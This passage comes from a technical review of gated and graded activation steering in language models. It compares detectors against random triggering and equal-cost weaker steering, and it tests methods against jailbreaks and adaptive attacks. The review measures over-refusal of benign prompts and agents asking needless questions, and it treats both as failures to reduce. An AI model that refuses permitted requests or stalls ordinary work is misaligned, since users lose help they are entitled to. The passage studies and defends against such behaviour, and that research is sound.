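Xun recommends reporting trigger counts on the inputs the gate is meant to catch. In live use, nobody knows which inputs those are, and a low trigger rate could mean either that targets are rare or that the gate is missing them. An operator can tell the difference by regularly sending the gate known targets that were not used to calibrate it. This takes few inputs. If a gate fires on none of 20 varied targets, its recall on such targets is almost certainly below 14%. The known targets should include disguised requests as well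 as plain ones, since MTK would have passed a test of plain requests alone.

Scores on ordinary traffic are also useful, because a shift in their distribution can reveal that the threshold no longer gives the intended firing rate, as happened across kinds of text in the memorisation study. The overall trigger rate is much less informative. Xun's three detectors together fired 135 times in 4,320 test generations, and on a dashboard that 3.1% rate would have looked like a working gate.

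## Testing the gate against random triggering and equal-cost steering

We can use trigger logs to check whether a gate fires on its targets, but not whether choosing those targets improved the result. Every gate makes a method steer less often, which reduces harm wherever the gate fires. Comparing a gate with always-on steering may therefore lead us to credit the detector for a reduction in harm that random triggering or weaker steering would also have achieved.

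### Coin flips and weaker pushes

Suppose a gate ignores the prompt and fires with probability $q$. It then delivers the same share of always-on steering's gain and of its harm:

$$\mathbb{E}[g\,G] = q\,\mathbb{E}[G], \qquad \mathbb{E}[g\,\Delta] = q\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta].$$

When steering's effect is plotted against its harm to benign tasks, random triggering gives a straight line from the unsteered model to always-on steering. A detector is useful only if the gate falls above that line, meaning that it keeps a larger share of always-on steering's effect than of its harm to benign tasks. Checking this requires no new experiment if the gate decides once per prompt.

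CAST passes easily on Alpaca prompts, where the gated Qwen 1.5 1.8B kept 83% of the added refusals of harmful prompts and 2.3% of the over-refusal. In Canesse and colleagues' harder test, the gate on Llama 3.1 kept 88% of the effect and 53% of the over-refusal, so it still beats a coin flip. On Llama 4 Scout, however, it kept 60% of the effect and 98% of the over-refusal. A coin flip that caused as much over-refusal would have kept 98% of the effect. (These shares are rough, because always-on steering added so little over-refusal to that model.)

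The other control steers every input, but with a strength $\alpha'$ low enough that the benign cost matches the gate's:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\alpha'}] = \mathbb{E}[g\,\Delta_{\alpha}], \qquad\text{then compare } \mathbb{E}[G_{\alpha'}] \text{ with } \mathbb{E}[g\,G_{\alpha}].$$

This is the harder control to beat if harm rises faster than gain as the steering strength increases, which is often the case. For example, cutting the strength of Joad and colleagues' refusal vectors on Gemma removed most of the refusals of benign prompts but few of the refusals of harmful ones.

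When a gate decides repeatedly within a reply, the straight line is only a guide, because steering at one token affects later tokens. Researchers then have to run the random gate, which should match the real gate in how often it steers and how long each stretch of steering lasts.

### Gated abstention at equal cost

Sadeghi and Becker ran the equal-cost comparison on PopQA, the factual questions on which they steered three models towards "unknown". The cost to benign tasks is the number of correct answers that turn into abstentions. The gain is the rise in abstention on uncertain errors, which are wrong answers that the model gives inconsistently.

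The main gate applies a probe to the last token of the question and fires if the score exceeds the 90th percentile of scores on questions the model answers correctly. An alternative gate uses the entropy of the first answer token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, and sets its threshold at the same percentile. Each cell below gives the number of correct answers lost, then the gain in percentage points. The random-triggering row is calculated from the straight line.

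| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on | 63 / 44.4 | 14 / 30.1 | 5 / 18.3 |
| Probe gate | 21 / 28.9 | 4 / 25.2 | 4 / 17.4 |
| Weaker always-on, same cost as probe gate | 21 / 24.9 | 4 / 12.2 | 4 / 15.0 |
| Random triggering, same cost as probe gate | 21 / 14.8 | 4 / 8.6 | 4 / 14.6 |
| Entropy gate | 29 / 40.0 | 6 / 22.8 | 4 / 18.0 |

The probe gate beats both controls in all three models, but only the Qwen result is convincing. In Qwen, the gate leads the weaker, equal-cost steering by 13 points, or about 16 of the 123 uncertain errors. The lead is about seven questions in Llama and eight in Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker interpolated the equal-cost figures between the steering strengths they tested and give no confidence intervals for them.

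On Llama, the probe gate avoided two-thirds of the lost answers and kept 65% of the gain. Weaker steering avoided just as many lost answers and kept 56% of the gain, so the usual comparison can credit detection with a benefit that is mostly available without it.

In Llama, the entropy gate looks better than the probe gate. It lost 29 correct answers, or 3.4 points. If the gain from ungated steering rises more slowly as it loses more correct answers, ungated steering weak enough to lose the same 3.4 points would have gained between 28 and 34 points, compared with the entropy gate's 40. The entropy gate's advantage makes sense because entropy directly measures the inconsistency that defines an uncertain error. In Qwen, however, the entropy gate lost two more correct answers than the probe gate and gained less.

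### A verdict that depends on one or two questions

Sadeghi and Becker also decided in advance that a gate would pass if it kept at least 80% of the gain that always-on steering produced on uncertain errors and caused at most half of the losses that always-on steering caused on correct answers. The probe gate passed only in Qwen, and the entropy gate only in Llama.

They then varied the probe's threshold. Each cell gives the percentage of the gain kept and the percentage of the cost remaining. Random triggering would make the two percentages equal.

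| Threshold (percentile) | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 91 / 63 | 95 / 64 | 98 / 100 |
| 80 | 86 / 59 | 97 / 57 | 98 / 100 |
| 85 | 79 / 54 | 92 / 43 | 98 / 80 |
| 90 | 70 / 41 | 86 / 36 | 98 / 80 |
| 95 | 61 / 22 | 81 / 36 | 92 / 80 |
| 97.5 | 54 / 19 | 59 / 29 | 87 / 60 |

Qwen's gate passes at thresholds from the 85th to the 95th percentile. Llama's gate never passes, because any threshold loose enough to keep 80% of steering's gain also keeps more than half of its side effects. It still performs well above random triggering at every threshold, and at the original threshold it also beats weaker steering. The pass mark is a fixed standard, so a gate can fail it even when its detector helps.

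The gate fails on Gemma at every threshold, but this result rests on very few lost answers. Always-on steering lost only five of Gemma's 644 correct answers, so each one changes the share of losses that remain with the gate by 20 percentage points. To pass, the gate could lose at most two. It lost four at the original threshold and three at the strictest, where one fewer would have changed the verdict. For the original threshold, an exact 95% interval for the share of these answers the gate would spare in a larger sample runs from 0.5% to 72%. Gemma's result is therefore compatible with both a nearly useless gate and one that passes comfortably. Qwen's pass is also uncertain. It lost 4 answers with the gate instead of 14, and the interval for the share of losses that remain reaches 58%.

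The sweep also shows that a false trigger can do much more harm than steering a typical correct answer. The original threshold was at roughly the 91st to 96th percentile of scores on correctly answered questions, so the gate should have fired on only 4–9% of them. In Llama, it still caused a third as much harm as steering all of them, which makes each false trigger about four to eight times as harmful as average. The probe was flagging the correct answers that the model was least sure of, and steering towards "unknown" changes those answers most easily.

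### Suspending steering in VERS

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) tested a gate directly against random triggering, and the gate performed worse. The task is to shorten the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Reasoning models often check their work in paragraphs that open with "Wait" or "Let me verify", and many of these checks change nothing.

Vitenko trained two models to build the steering vector, one that describes an activation in words and one that turns the description back into an activation. At 35 points where a reasoning model was about to express doubt, he edited the description to predict the next step of the solution instead. The steering vector is the average change in the rebuilt activations. *VERS* adds it at every paragraph break in the reasoning after the first 256 tokens.

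On the full GSM8K test, this cut the number of tokens by 45.8% and accuracy by only 0.82 points. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style questions graded by difficulty, accuracy did not change on the easiest problems (level 1) but fell by 8.2 points on the hardest (level 5). Hard problems probably need some of their checks, so a gate that kept those checks might recover the lost accuracy.

To find out which checks were useful, Vitenko made the unsteered model give an answer just before and just after each of 43,539 checks. Only 1.8% of the checks turned a wrong answer into a right one. The answer was right both times for 41.4% of checks, making them redundant, and wrong both times for 55.6%. At each paragraph break, a probe on the activations could predict whether a useful check came next, with an AUROC of 0.84.

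Unlike the gates in earlier sections, this one turns steering off, because steering is on by default. When the probe predicts a useful check, the gate suspends steering at that break and the next three. A miss therefore removes a useful check, which may lower accuracy, while a false trigger lets the model write unnecessary text, which uses more tokens.

Like the gate, the control suspended steering in blocks of four breaks, but it started the blocks at random. Vitenko adjusted how often the control started a block until it left nearly the same share of breaks unsteered as the gate (28.2% for the control and 27.8% for the gate). Both ran on 400 hard MATH questions, with four answers to each.

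| Measure | Probe gate | Random suspension | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.75% | 87.75% | −1.0 points (−2.69 to +0.62) |
| Tokens saved | 20.1% | 29.5% | −9.34 points (−12.37 to −6.64) |

The accuracy difference is 16 answers out of 1,600 and could be chance, but the interval allows at most a small advantage for the gate. The gate's disadvantage in tokens is much larger than chance would plausibly explain. Without the control, a reader could easily have credited the 86.75% result to the probe.

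### Why a decent probe made a poor gate

The useful checks were too rare for this probe. They followed only 769 of the 150,501 paragraph breaks, or about 0.5%. The gate fired on the 10% of breaks with the highest scores, which caught 36.6% of the useful checks in unsteered reasoning. Its precision was therefore about

$$\frac{0.0051 \times 0.366}{0.10} \approx 1.9\%.$$

Random firing at the same rate would catch 10% of the useful checks, so the probe was almost four times as good as chance, and yet about 98% of its firings did not precede one. Vitenko counted what happened in 200 solutions per version:

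| Version | Useful checks per solution | Redundant checks per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.735 | 21.125 |
| Steered at every break | 0.115 | 1.255 |
| Random suspension | 0.24 | 2.91 |
| Probe gate | 0.48 | 7.595 |

The gate kept twice as many useful checks as random suspension, but also 2.6 times as many redundant ones. It tended to fire at the start of a run of doubt, and suspending steering there let the whole run proceed. The straight-line rule for random triggering also fails here. Random suspension left 28% of breaks unsteered but brought back only 8% of the redundant checks that steering had removed, probably because a model that has been steered for several paragraphs doesn't start doubting again as soon as steering stops.

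Oddly, accuracy did not improve even though there were twice as many useful checks. If each of the extra 0.24 checks per solution had rescued an answer, accuracy would have been up to 24 points higher. The problem seems to be how checks are labelled. A check counts as useful if the answer improves during it, but, as Vitenko points out, the model might have corrected the mistake later anyway. He also tried to build a more selective vector from redundant checks alone, but it pointed in nearly the same direction as one built from useful checks and did no better.

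Weaker steering may be the better remedy. On another 400 MATH questions of mixed difficulty, full-strength steering cut token use by 32.2% and accuracy by 3.12 points, while half-strength steering cut them by 29.8% and 1.62 points, although the intervals for the two accuracy losses overlap. Halving the strength helped less on competition problems, where it reduced the accuracy loss from 7.0 points to 5.6.

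### Steering changes the gate's own readings

Vitenko set the threshold so that the probe would fire at 10% of breaks in unsteered reasoning. In the gated runs, it fired at 12.1% of the breaks where steering could act. The two figures come from different questions and different sets of breaks, so they don't prove that steering shifted the scores, but there is good reason to expect that it did. Each suspension lets more doubt into the text, which could raise later scores and create a feedback loop, as with the token-level gate for abstention.

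Steering can also make a gate fire less often. Eshraghi and colleagues steer tokens that match the desired behaviour poorly, and in their linear model each steered token makes the next one match better. If the gate steers a fraction $p$ of tokens, the average match rises by $gp/(1-\phi)$, where $g$ is the shift from steering one token and $\phi$ is the fraction of that shift that carries over to the next token.

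Take $\phi = 0.5$ and $g$ equal to half a standard deviation of the scores, so that the rise is $p$ standard deviations. A threshold at the median would fire on half of the tokens in unsteered text. Under steering, if the scores keep their bell-shaped distribution and their spread, the rate has to satisfy

$$p = \Phi(-p), \qquad\text{which gives } p \approx 0.36,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The gate would steer 36% of tokens instead of 50%. For this reason, Eshraghi and colleagues calibrate their gates with steering switched on, and they warn that calibrating on unsteered text would leave part of the budget unspent. (They explain that each intervention "lowers the alignment" that later decisions depend on, but in their own model it raises it.)

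A fair random control has to fire at the same rate as the real gate does during steering. In the example above, a random gate set to the intended 50% would steer many more tokens than the real one and would look worse for that reason alone.

### A fixed budget of steered tokens

Eshraghi and colleagues build the random control into the whole experiment. They give every gate the same budget, the share of tokens it may steer, along with the same vector and strength. The gates then differ only in which tokens they choose:

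- **Random** steers each token with a fixed probability.
- **High entropy** steers where the model is unsure of the next token, and **rising entropy** steers where that uncertainty has just increased.
- **Low SAE error** steers tokens that a sparse autoencoder reconstructs well.
- **CFP** steers the tokens that match the wanted behaviour least.
- **CLABS** also takes into account whether recent tokens have fallen short.

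They then measured how often each gate fired on the test prompts. At a budget of 50%, the random gate steered 48–53% of tokens across the tests, CFP 48–51% and CLABS 48–52%. No gate was more than four points off its budget in any test, so CFP and CLABS did not gain an advantage by steering more tokens.

The tests covered toxicity, fear and sadness in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In all six combinations, CFP and CLABS changed behaviour more than any other gate with the same budget. At the smallest budgets, their effect was two to three times that of random triggering or the entropy gates. When CLABS steered about half of the tokens, it produced 89–92% of always-on steering's effect on fear and sadness. The gates' effects converged at large budgets because nearly every token was steered.

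The fluency test again used Gemma's replies to ordinary instructions. The table gives the rise in log-perplexity under each gate as a share of the rise under always-on steering, calculated from the published perplexities.

| Gate | 20% budget | 50% budget | 80% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 47% | 94% |
| Rising entropy | 15% | 42% | 89% |
| High entropy | 13% | 34% | 78% |
| Low SAE error | 9% | 28% | 65% |
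| CFP | 1% | 11% | 33% |
| CLABS | −1% | 7% | 24% |

Random triggering at budgets of 20% and 50% causes harm roughly in proportion to the budget, as predicted. CFP and CLABS do far less harm at every budget. They were also the only gates for which two judge models preferred the steered model's answers to the unsteered model's at every budget.

Some of the fluency advantage may come from firing less often rather than from choosing better tokens. The measured firing rates are for the toxicity and emotion tests. If Eshraghi and colleagues kept the thresholds from the toxicity prompts, CFP and CLABS may have fired less often on ordinary instructions, which contain less toxicity, while the random gate would have kept firing at its full rate. Users would want a gate to fire less on harmless text, but the comparison would then no longer be at equal rates.

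The experiment also uses the same steering strength throughout, so it doesn't test a weaker version of always-on steering. CFP and CLABS clearly beat random triggering, but weaker steering on every token might have worked just as well.

### Unnecessary questions from an agent

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026), the study of agent failures, makes the strongest claim for gating. The researchers gave small language models one-line tasks such as "Ship the Sam draft now" and a workspace of three items. The model had to act on one item or ask a question. Each instruction appeared with two sets of items, one that made the request clear and one that made it ambiguous. Qwen 2.5 3B asked a needless question in response to 84% of the clear requests.

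The gate combines two linear probes at the token where the model commits to asking or acting. It fires only if one probe indicates that the request is clear and the other predicts that the model is about to ask. The method then changes the activations at that token only, along a single direction, to make the model act.

Zavattari and colleagues tested this on 200 fresh scenarios for each of three random seeds. They scored it with a simulated overseer, a rule-based program that watches some of the episodes and steps in when the agent fails. If the overseer watches $W$ of $N$ episodes and intervenes in $I$ of them, its burden is

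$$B = \frac{W + 2I}{N}, \qquad \text{IRR} = \frac{B_{\text{before}} - B_{\text{after}}}{B_{\text{before}}}.$$

The intervention reduction rate (IRR) is the share of the burden that a method removes. For example, if an overseer watches 60 of 200 episodes and intervenes in 10, the burden is 0.40. If the method reduces this to watching 40 and intervening in 2, the burden falls to 0.22 and the IRR is 45%.

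| Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures, unsteered / gated | 91 / 24 | 86 / 17 | 95 / 16 |
| Interventions, unsteered / gated | 67 / 9 | 65 / 0 | 72 / 2 |
| Interventions, prompt only | 80 | 66 | 82 |
| IRR, gated | 73% | 91% | 87% |
| IRR, prompt only | −20% | −1% | −11% |

The prompt told the model not to ask unnecessary questions, and it made results slightly worse with every seed. This was one wording on one small model, but it shows that simply asking the model didn't produce the gain that steering did. The failure counts are better evidence than the IRR, which depends on which episodes the overseer happens to watch. When Zavattari and colleagues reran the overseer 1,000 times on the first seed, the IRR ranged from 45% to 95%.

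Steering did little harm on benign tasks. With steering, the model acted without asking on two to four more of the roughly 100 ambiguous requests per seed. The burden formula counts these errors the same as the needless questions that steering removed, but the errors may matter more, since sending the wrong draft is worse than asking about it. The gate also fired on two of 36 unrelated test items, a false-trigger rate of 5.6% with an interval from about 1% to 19%, so the claim that it "essentially never" fires off-target is too strong.

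### Does the selectivity come from the gate?

Zavattari and colleagues conclude that "selectivity lives in the gate", mainly because of a result on a second model, Gemma 2 2B. As a control, they kept the gate but replaced the steering direction with a "style" direction, computed by comparing the model when told to always ask with the model when told to never ask. This control did nothing on Qwen, but on Gemma it beat the intended direction, with an IRR of 89% against 63%. The two directions overlap considerably on Gemma (a cosine of about 0.5) and hardly at all on Qwen.

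Since the gate was the same for both directions, Gemma's 26-point gap must come from the effect of each firing. That is good evidence that the best direction varies between models, so it makes sense to try several. But this control tests only the direction. A test of the gate would keep the direction and either make the gate fire at random or remove it, and the main results include neither comparison.

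The published counts still make it very likely that this gate works better than random triggering. If all the failures on clear requests were needless questions, gating removed at least 84% of them on every seed. To remove as many, a random gate would have to steer at least 84% of all decisions, including about 78 of the 93 legitimate questions. It could match the real gate's loss of only two to four legitimate questions if steering turned no more than about 5% of those 78 into actions. This seems unlikely for steering strong enough to remove nearly all the needless questions. It is harder to say whether weaker steering on every decision would do as well, because that depends on whether needless questions are easier to remove than legitimate ones.

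### Where the choice of moments mattered

The agent's gate and the *VERS* gate both use linear probes on activations, but the agent's gate probably prevented most of the harm, while the *VERS* gate did worse than chance on tokens. Part of the difference is that the *VERS* gate's target is much rarer. Needless questions made up over 40% of the agent's decisions, and its probes could identify them almost perfectly. Useful checks followed only 0.5% of paragraph breaks, and the *VERS* probe caught about a third of them. Low precision also matters more for the *VERS* gate than for a gate that decides once per prompt, because the useful checks and the wasted tokens are in the same answer.

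Each firing in the agent study also changed only one decision between asking and acting, whereas a firing in *VERS* suspended steering for four paragraph breaks and could allow a long run of doubt. Suspending steering for one break might work better with the same probe, and this would be easy to test.

The detector's signal also has to indicate how much steering will help. CFP and CLABS measure the quantity that steering changes, so they select tokens where steering can help a lot. Entropy worked well for abstention in Llama, where uncertain answers are the ones steering can change, but it did not predict well where steering would reduce toxicity. In *VERS*, the probe predicted which checks would correct an answer, but keeping more of those checks did not improve accuracy.

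On this account, the agent's gate should work less well on Phi-4, a fourteen-billion-parameter model. Zavattari and colleagues found that four of the five models they studied represented a request as clear even when they asked about it needlessly, which is the mismatch that the gate detects. Phi-4, also in the study, asked needless questions mainly when its activations suggested real uncertainty about the request. A gate that fires only when the activations indicate certainty would miss more of these questions, and a better threshold could catch them only if the gate also fired on more ambiguous requests.

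## Graded and partial interventions: AlphaSteer, DSAS and GAPS

A gate protects only the inputs on which it stays closed. When it opens, the model is steered at full strength, so even with a perfect detector the reply is as good or as bad as it would be under always-on steering.

This hardly matters for refusals. In one *AlphaSteer* example, Llama 3.1 8B receives an encoded request for a plan to break into a company's systems and steal data. With an always-on refusal vector, the model replied in the same encoding, but its reply decodes to nonsense that begins "We the Orderrinch to notice the strategory". The steering achieved its purpose because the reply contains no usable plan.

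Steering a model towards a fluent, non-toxic answer is harder. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) steered a model away from bananas, which stood in for toxic content. Given a story about a monkey that loves eating, the unsteered model continued with bananas. In one steered version, the monkey loves eating numbers and lives in a text file. The detector triggered correctly and the steering removed the bananas, but the answer was not one a user would want.

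Many tests of steering would not catch this. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, point out that researchers have mostly studied steering vectors on multiple-choice and toy tasks, in which the model writes too little for broken text to show. They tested steering on free-form summaries and found that it effectively controlled properties such as sentiment and readability.

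To limit the damage, AlphaSteer and DSAS (dynamically scaled activation steering) steer only as much as the input requires. GAPS also restricts which entries of the activations change.

### AlphaSteer's linear map

AlphaSteer replaces the switch with a matrix $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ that computes the push from the activations themselves:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\boldsymbol{\Delta}\mathbf{h}.$$

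The matrix should send benign activations to zero and harmful ones to the refusal vector $\mathbf{r}$. To build it, the researchers collected the last-token activations of about 14,000 benign prompts as the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{H}_b$. They then looked for directions that these activations hardly use:

$$\mathbf{H}_b\mathbf{H}_b^\top = \mathbf{U}\boldsymbol{\Lambda}\mathbf{U}^\top, \qquad \mathbf{P} = \hat{\mathbf{U}}\hat{\mathbf{U}}^\top.$$

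Each column of $\mathbf{U}$ is a direction, and its eigenvalue in $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}$ is the total squared length of the benign activations along it. The columns whose eigenvalues are zero form $\hat{\mathbf{U}}$ and span the null space. Multiplying by $\mathbf{P}$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies in that null space, so $\mathbf{P}\mathbf{h}$ is zero for every benign training prompt.

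AlphaSteer uses far more prompts than the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B's activations, so probably no direction is completely unused. It therefore treats the 60% of directions with the smallest eigenvalues as if they were unused, which makes the push on benign prompts small but not exactly zero.

The last step uses the activations $\mathbf{H}_m$ of about 2,000 harmful prompts. The researchers set $\boldsymbol{\Delta} = \tilde{\boldsymbol{\Delta}}\mathbf{P}$ and solve

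$$\min_{\tilde{\boldsymbol{\Delta}}}\ \lVert\tilde{\boldsymbol{\Delta}}\mathbf{P}\mathbf{H}_m - \mathbf{R}\rVert^2 + \kappa\,\lVert\tilde{\boldsymbol{\Delta}}\mathbf{P}\rVert^2,$$

where every column of $\mathbf{R}$ is a copy of $\mathbf{r}$ and $\kappa$ discourages large entries. This is regularised linear regression, which has an exact solution.

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, and the benign training prompts were at $(3, 0)$ and $(5, 0)$. The eigenvalues would be 34 along the horizontal axis and 0 along the vertical, so $\mathbf{P}$ would delete the first coordinate and keep the second. With one harmful training prompt at $(3, 2)$, a refusal vector of $(-2, 2)$ and no regularisation, the solution is

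$$\boldsymbol{\Delta} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\Delta}\begin{pmatrix}4\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\Delta}\begin{pmatrix}3\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-2\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

A new benign prompt at $(4, 0)$ stays where it is, while the harmful prompt gets the whole refusal vector.

In this example, the push is always a multiple of $\mathbf{r}$, equal to half the second coordinate. The same holds in any number of dimensions. Because $\mathbf{R}$ repeats a single vector, the exact solution has the form $\boldsymbol{\Delta} = \mathbf{r}\mathbf{w}^\top$, so

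$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{r}.$$

AlphaSteer is therefore ordinary refusal steering with a linear score in place of the gate. The score has no threshold and should be near 0 for benign prompts and near 1 for harmful ones.

### Jailbreak defence and benign tasks

The researchers applied seven kinds of jailbreak to 100 harmful questions and had GPT-4o judge whether the model rejected each request. They also measured compliance on XSTest's safe prompts, win rate on AlpacaEval (a test of general instructions) and accuracy on two maths benchmarks. Each cell below gives the average defence success, then the average of the four benign scores. The defence averages are recalculated from the seven attack scores because some of the published averages don't match them.

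| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49.4 / 67.1 | 20.6 / 77.6 | 24.7 / 63.8 |
| Always-on refusal vector | 100.0 / 29.1 | 100.0 / 19.7 | 99.4 / 2.4 |
| CAST | 83.1 / 30.2 | 67.3 / 30.1 | 73.0 / 25.3 |
| Surgical | 82.9 / 59.3 | 80.3 / 53.5 | 34.3 / 59.2 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 77.0 / 64.0 | 47.1 / 63.9 | 29.9 / 53.4 |
| Circuit Breaker | 84.4 / 43.6 | 86.6 / 33.9 | 70.1 / 58.4 |
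| AlphaSteer | 92.7 / 67.3 | 97.3 / 75.9 | 98.1 / 62.4 |

Surgical and Jailbreak Antidote refine the steering direction but apply it to every input, while Circuit Breaker retrains the model. AlphaSteer has the best result in every column, except that always-on steering has higher defence scores. AlphaSteer kept 86% of always-on steering's defence gain on Llama, 97% on Qwen and 98% on Gemma. Compared with the unsteered models, the average score on benign tasks rose slightly on Llama and fell by less than two points on Qwen and Gemma.

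The comparison with CAST is of limited use because CAST's low scores don't come from its gate alone. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K was 0% with CAST and 65% with the always-on refusal vector. A gate that only switches a vector on and off should do hardly any worse than leaving that vector on, so CAST must have been using a more damaging vector or a higher strength.

AlphaSteer also blocked more requests than always-on steering (95.5% against 79.5%) under an adaptive attack, in which the researchers optimised attack strings against the steered Llama model itself. They credit AlphaSteer's more complex geometry, but AlphaSteer differs from always-on steering only in the multiple of $\mathbf{r}$ that it adds. The attack strings may be strange enough to move the activations far outside the benign space, which would raise that multiple above 1.

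### When a benign input gets part of the push

False triggers and misses are both partial in AlphaSteer. In the two-dimensional example, a benign prompt at $(4, 0.5)$ gets a quarter of the refusal vector because it differs slightly from anything in the training data. A harmful prompt at $(4, 0.2)$ gets only a tenth of the vector. A harmful prompt at $(4, -1)$ would move away from refusal, as happens when SCANS applies the wrong sign.

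How much steering a benign input gets depends on how well the training data cover its activations. For Llama, the share of an activation's squared length that lies inside the benign space was between 95.9% and 99.3% across layers. But steering is proportional to length, not squared length. If 4% of the squared length lies outside the benign space, the component outside has $\sqrt{0.04} = 20\%$ of the activation's length, and it produces steering to the extent that it lines up with $\mathbf{w}$.

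AlphaSteer works well on at least one subject missing from its benign training data. When the researchers removed all maths from that data, average coverage of maths prompts fell from 97% to 92%, but accuracy barely changed. The largest drop was for Qwen, from 95% to 91% on GSM8K, in a test of only 100 questions.

Cutting the benign data did far more harm. With 3,000 benign prompts instead of 14,000, Llama's average benign score fell from 67.3 to 52.9, and compliance on XSTest's safe prompts fell from 91.2% to 58%. As the benign data shrank, AlphaSteer behaved more like the always-on steering it was meant to improve on, and with 1,000 prompts its defence success reached 99.7%, almost the same as for always-on steering.

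The share of directions that count as empty works rather like a threshold. These are the results for Llama, in percent:

| Directions treated as empty | Defence success | XSTest compliance | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.9 | 92.8 | 50.9 | 81 |
| 30% | 92.4 | 92.4 | 49.9 | 80 |
| 60% | 92.7 | 91.2 | 48.1 | 84 |
| 90% | 97.9 | 88.4 | 45.3 | 78 |
| 99% | 98.9 | 78.0 | 34.3 | 33 |

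The researchers chose 60%, but 30% gives nearly the same defence and a slightly better win rate. The win rate declines steadily from the start, but GSM8K accuracy changes little up to 90% and then collapses, so testing only maths would miss most of the decline in win rate.

### DSAS: scaling the push at every token

DSAS can wrap around almost any steering method. If $T(\mathbf{h})$ is the steered version of an activation, DSAS mixes it with the original:

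$$\mathbf{h}' = \big(1-g(\mathbf{h})\big)\,\mathbf{h} + g(\mathbf{h})\,T(\mathbf{h}), \qquad g(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\boldsymbol{\theta}^\top\mathbf{h}+b)}}.$$

When $T$ adds a vector $\alpha\mathbf{v}$, this reduces to $\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + g(\mathbf{h})\,\alpha\mathbf{v}$. Dr. No's graded gate sets a single steering strength from the prompt, while DSAS sets a separate strength for each token at each steered layer.

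Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained the gates on just 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. They averaged the activations over each sentence because nobody had labelled the toxic words. On 600 new comments, the gates classified 76% to 80% correctly. An on/off gate with that accuracy would wrongly steer or wrongly skip at least one comment in five, whereas DSAS steers a borderline comment at about half strength. Within toxic comments, DSAS also steered a token that people had marked as toxic more strongly than an unmarked one 70% to 76% of the time.

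The next table shows the percentage of toxicity in replies to prompts designed to provoke it. For each method, the researchers chose the steering strength that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%, relative to the unsteered model. LinEAS, one of the steering methods they combined with DSAS, rescales and shifts every entry of the activations instead of adding a fixed vector.

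| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| Always-on vector | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| The same vector with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Always-on LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |

Always-on steering had to stay within the same limits, so the comparison is between methods with roughly equal side effects. DSAS does better than always-on steering on all three models with both steering methods, and also with a third method that the table leaves out. This is good evidence that the gates do more than reduce the overall steering strength.

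CAST reduced toxicity on Gemma much less than the always-on vector did. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues attribute this to an overly restrictive gate. Raising the steering strength can't help on prompts where a gate stays closed, whereas a graded gate with the same low confidence would still apply some steering to them.

AlphaSteer also did worse than the always-on vector on two of the three models. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues suggest that its matrix has too many parameters and overfits small training sets, but the exact solution contains only two vectors, $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{w}$. If they fitted AlphaSteer to sets as small as their own, a shortage of benign data is a more likely cause, since 32 sentences could cover very little of the space that benign activations occupy.

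### GAPS: a gate for each neuron

DSAS decides how hard to push, but it still pushes every neuron, meaning every entry of the activations. The researchers behind *GAPS* argue that much of this is wasted. Some neurons carry no information about toxicity, and others may already have a non-toxic value, so moving either kind only disturbs the model. Their method multiplies the vector by two masks of zeros and ones:

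$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,g(\mathbf{h})\,\big(\mathbf{m}^{\text{sep}}\odot\mathbf{m}^{\text{post}}(\mathbf{h})\odot\mathbf{v}\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $g$ is the gate of CAST or DSAS, which still decides when to steer.

The separability mask, $\mathbf{m}^{\text{sep}}$, stays the same for every input. For each neuron $d$, the researchers compute an AUROC for how well its value alone separates toxic from non-toxic examples. They keep the neuron if

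$$\left|\text{AUROC}_d - \tfrac12\right| > 7\,\sigma_0, \qquad \sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{N_1+N_2+1}{12\,N_1N_2}},$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of examples, and $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation that chance alone would produce. This rule requires a neuron's signal to be real, but not strong. With the 5,000 examples of each kind in the toxicity experiment, $7\sigma_0$ is about 0.04, so a neuron with an AUROC of 0.55 qualifies.

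The posterior mask, $\mathbf{m}^{\text{post}}$, changes at every token. It assumes that each neuron's values follow a bell curve on toxic text and another on non-toxic text. It steers neuron $d$ only if

$$\frac{\mathcal{N}(h_d;\mu_d^{\text{tox}},\sigma_d^{\text{tox}})}{\mathcal{N}(h_d;\mu_d^{\text{tox}},\sigma_d^{\text{tox}}) + \mathcal{N}(h_d;\mu_d^{\text{non}},\sigma_d^{\text{non}})} > \frac12,$$

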